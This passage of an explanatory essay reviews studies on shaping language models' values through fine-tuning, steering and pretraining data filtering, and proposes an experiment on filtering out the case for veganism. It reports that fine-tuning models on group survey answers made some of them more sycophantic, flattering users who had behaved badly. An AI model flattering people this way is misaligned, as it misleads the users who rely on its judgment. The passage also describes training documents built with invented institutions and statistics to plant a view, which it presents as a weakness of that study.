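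For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy on a similar number of exchanges in which a user asked a question about an animal, such as how yaks are treated on organic farms, and an assistant gave a compassionate answer.

They tested both copies on their own benchmark, Animal Norms In Moral Assessment (ANIMA). It has 26 questions, including one about how a city might move a colony of foxes out of a park. A judge model scores each answer on whichever of 13 criteria apply, such as whether it suggests less harmful alternatives or considers harm to animals that the user did not mention. Nobody has yet compared the judge's scores with those of human experts. An answer can also score well without objecting to meat, so the benchmark measures a concern for animals that many people share rather than a dissenting position such as veganism.

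The copy trained on documents scored 77 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the copy trained on questions and answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then gave both copies ordinary assistant training unrelated to animals.

| Unrelated training examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

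The advantage of the documents was gone after 5,000 unrelated examples, and most of the early gain had disappeared by the halfway point. This is a poor result for anyone hoping to make a lasting change to a model's default, since real post-training uses far more examples.

The model may have kept some of its added concern for animals. In another experiment, the researchers trained one copy on animal documents and another on documents about urban density, then gave both the 5,000 unrelated examples. The first scored 55.7 per cent on ANIMA and the second 44.8 per cent. In the table, the question-and-answer copy also gained 11 points from training that did not involve animals, so part of the score probably reflects general skill at answering questions.

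The order of training may also matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite work by Tice and colleagues in which the effects of similar documents survived later fine-tuning. Tice's team started from base models, whereas the copies in the table had been through post-training before they were trained on the documents.

### Unequal amounts of text and invented authorities

The documents contained 5.12 million tokens (words or word fragments) about compassion and the answers only 0.19 million, so one copy learned from about 27 times as much relevant text as the other. This was because the documents were long and training on questions and answers counted only the assistant's replies, which averaged 74 tokens, so matching the documents would have taken about 69,000 replies. The amount of text could explain the whole difference between 77 and 40 per cent, which makes that difference weak evidence that documents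 work better than conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge the problem and say that they are comparing two whole training procedures.

The documents also relied heavily on appeals to authority. The instructions for writing them drew on a list of 50 institutions and called for "realistic statistics". One memo credits the University of California, Berkeley with discovering that well-trained AI assistants "naturally develop empathy for non-human entities". The research and the figures were made up. Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that such appeals were especially effective, and that documents linking compassion to AI assistants worked better than documents about animals alone.

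This makes the experiment a doubtful analogy for reviving a minority opinion. A lawyer who wants a court to adopt an old dissent gives the judges its reasons. Training on the synthetic documents was more like telling the judges that every other court had already adopted it. The model may have learned that assistants are expected to show concern for animals, which is closer to conformity than to being persuaded by a dissenter, and it also learned some false facts.

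### The three tests applied to the animal study

The experiment does not clearly pass the small-data test. Five million tokens is small compared with a pre-training corpus, but it is roughly the length of forty novels, which is plenty to teach a model something new. The results also varied with which model wrote the documents. After training on 1,000 documents from the same template, Llama scored 47 per cent when Gemini wrote them, 37 per cent when Grok did, and 38 per cent when Claude did. If the documents had only brought out a concern that Llama already had, their wording should have mattered less, although each figure may come from a single training run.

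The results on new cases are better. ANIMA includes invented creatures, such as the Klyr, small crustacean-like animals that a marine biologist wants to collect from deep-sea vents. The copy trained on animal documents also scored higher than the urban-density copy on questions about compassion for humans, such as how to treat a homeless person who asks for money outside an office. This difference was statistically significant before and after the unrelated training.

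However, the documents repeated the same phrases about welfare across 40 subject areas, so Llama could have learned to mention welfare whatever the subject. The researchers did not test whether it could produce pro-animal arguments that were not in the documents. The document-trained copy also did slightly worse than the other copy at noticing large-scale harm to animals that the user had not brought up, which is the part of the benchmark that comes closest to testing the model's default behavior.

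Every model in the study, including the urban-density copy, had been pre-trained on text about animal welfare. Comparing them therefore shows that the subject of the new documents mattered, but not whether the earlier text did. Brazilek and Tidmarsh show that developers can strengthen a moral concern, but they don't establish how much of it was there before fine-tuning.

### Steering with fifty examples

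Researchers are less likely to teach a model something new if they don't train its weights. Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2025), in *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback*, ran two base models on 50 labelled examples, with and without a comment written from a particular perspective. They used a sparse autoencoder, the tool Tam used to look for partisan features, to find the average difference between the model's internal states with and without the comment. Adding this difference to the internal states on new questions steered the model towards that perspective without the comment being repeated.

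On questions from international opinion surveys, steering brought the models' answers closer to people's. The distance between them, where 0 is a perfect match, fell from 0.345 to 0.291 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.414 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. Supplying full comments with every question reduced it more, to 0.245 and 0.239 respectively.

Fifty examples and one adjustment cannot add much information, so the models probably already had most of what they needed to move closer to these opinions. But the comments came from outside the models, and the surveys measure national opinion, not dissent. The method was also less reliable on two legal tasks. Steering doubled Llama's score for detecting hate speech but lowered Gemma's from 37 to 21. Luo, Dahan and Zhu conclude that steering does not improve a model's understanding of a task. If a model has learned only a caricature of veganism, this steering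 would probably make it express the caricature more often.

### Novels from seven decades

Fine-tuning on old books may be one way to bring out the views of the past. Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules” for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, collected 593 popular novels published between 1950 and 2019 and trained separate copies of three models on the books from each decade. They then had the models complete each of several sentences 50 times, including one about meeting a company's chief executive, and counted which social groups appeared.

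Llama 3 70B made the chief executive a woman in 8 per cent of answers after training on text from the 1950s and in 22 per cent after training on text from the 2010s, a difference of only seven answers. The share of answers that blamed a Muslim for defacing a monument was 22 per cent for the 1950s copy and 48 per cent for the 2010s copy. Other results are hard to interpret as a record of attitudes. For example, the 1950s copy made a mathematician Black in 28 per cent of answers, against 6 per cent for the 2010s copy.

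Fine-tuning on the novels seems to have taught the models something new more than it brought out what they already contained. It reduced references to Islam in Llama and increased them in Google's Gemini, and overall the three models' answers became more alike. If the novels had mainly brought out what each model already contained, the answers should have stayed further apart. Madhusudan and colleagues also attribute the biases mostly to the books.

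They also attempted a small no-exposure test. They trained one copy of Gemini on novels from Books3, a collection that developers have used to train language models, and another on novels that were not in it. The two copies reproduced names and places from the period about equally well. This is weak evidence about views, because the researchers compared recall of names and because Gemini's earlier training may have included the other novels from another source. The novels were also bestsellers, which are unlikely to contain the opinions that lost.

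### Flattery and flattened groups

Fine-tuning a model to speak for a group can change how it treats all users. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained four models to match the survey answers of 13 American groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or give in to them. One test used 200 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other readers decided that they had.

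Models trained on Democrats' answers generally affirmed the people who wrote these posts more than before, and models trained on Republicans' answers affirmed them less. The models trained on Democrats' answers were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. So they became more flattering but also firmer, and averaging the two measures would hide both changes. Zhao and colleagues caution that some of the change in affirmation may not be flattery. A model that has absorbed a group's opinions about family duties will judge a family quarrel differently, whoever is asking.

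The same amount of training also helped some groups more than others. The models' match with women's answers improved about three times as much as their match with men's, and it improved more for Democrats, whom the models already matched better, than for Republicans. Each group's most common answer counted as correct and every other answer as wrong, even one that a large minority of the group had chosen. A model trained this way to speak for vegans would ignore vegans who disagree with the majority, for example about whether it is acceptable to eat mussels.

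Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found a similar loss when they fine-tuned six models on the World Values Survey. The training improved the average match with people from 14 countries by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but the models then gave nearly the same answers for everyone. Differences between people from different countries averaged 37.9 on one scale. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 on that scale before fine-tuning, and every fine-tuned model scored below 11.

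When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, about 54 per cent of people answered "somewhat", but almost all of the trained models chose "not very much" every time. That answer was only one step away from most people's, so it earned partial credit almost everywhere. For one Nigerian persona, the match got worse in every family of models, and in the Qwen models it fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Leaving American and Australian answers out of the training data did not stop the models from converging on a single answer. A developer who judged these models by their average score would see an improvement and miss that training had made the match worse for some people.

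### A model that never learned medicine

The no-exposure test requires a model that never learned the material. Rathi and Radford (2026) built such models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, though for medical knowledge rather than values. They trained a classifier to recognise medical words and passages and used it to filter a pre-training corpus. In the strictest version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and kept the rest of the document. They then trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch.

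The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and did slightly worse on biology but no worse on other subjects. A model trained on the full corpus could have matched the most strictly filtered model at predicting medical text using one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It would have needed about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents removed instead. Token filtering was more thorough because it also caught medical passages in documents about other things.

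The researchers then tried to teach the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on medical papers. For comparison, they took a model that had learned medicine normally and applied an unlearning method, which scrambles a model's internal representations of a subject. They measured how much medical text each model needed to match an ordinary one. The strictly filtered model needed 13 times as much as the unlearned one.

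The unlearned model started out worse than the filtered ones at predicting medical text but caught up sooner. Its initial score did not show that it still had the knowledge, which is the difficulty Donoway and colleagues describe; only the amount of retraining it needed did. Dierking and colleagues' models quickly became steerable again after brief recognition training, which suggests that they too had kept the opinions, but the study had no comparison model that had never learned them.

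### The missing experiment

None of these studies applied such a filter to a moral view. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering for a model's character, but they did not test this.

For veganism, the experiment would need three models, identical except for their training text. Researchers would train one on the full corpus, one on a corpus without the case for veganism, and one on a corpus missing the same amount of text on an unrelated subject. The third model would show how much damage comes from training on less text. After giving all three the same post-training, researchers would fine-tune them on vegan answers about food and test them on questions about leather, zoos and medical research. Vegans would judge whether they recognised the arguments.

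If the full model needs n₁ examples to reach a set standard and the filtered model needs n₂, the share of the work that earlier reading had already done is

s = 1 − n₁ / n₂

If the full model needs 50 examples and the filtered one needs 400, s is 0.875, so the vegan writing in the corpus reduced the number of examples needed by seven-eighths. If both need 50, s is zero. The filtered model would still give vegan answers some small probability, so the experiment measures how many examples it takes to bring the view out, not whether the model can express it at all.

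Filtering out a view would be harder than filtering out medicine. A word like "catheter" almost always marks a medical passage, whereas the case for veganism uses ordinary words such as "cow", "pain" and "wrong". Rathi and Radford make the related point that words used in toxic language still appear in harmless contexts after filtering. Text can be sorted by viewpoint to some extent. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) describes classifiers that sort whole documents by political leaning and by stance on policy issues, across the training corpora of three model families. But an article attacking veganism may contain a fair summary of the case for it, so a filter would have to work on passages. Even a few missed passages could matter, since GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from scattered phrases in English documents.

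Researchers could also apply the filter in stages, first removing only what vegans wrote, then their opponents' summaries as well, and finally all writing about whether animals suffer. If the number of examples needed rose at the first stage, the model had been relying on the vegans' own writing. If it rose only at the last stage, the model could derive the vegan case from what other people wrote about animals, much as a society can reach a dissenter's position without anyone having read the dissent.
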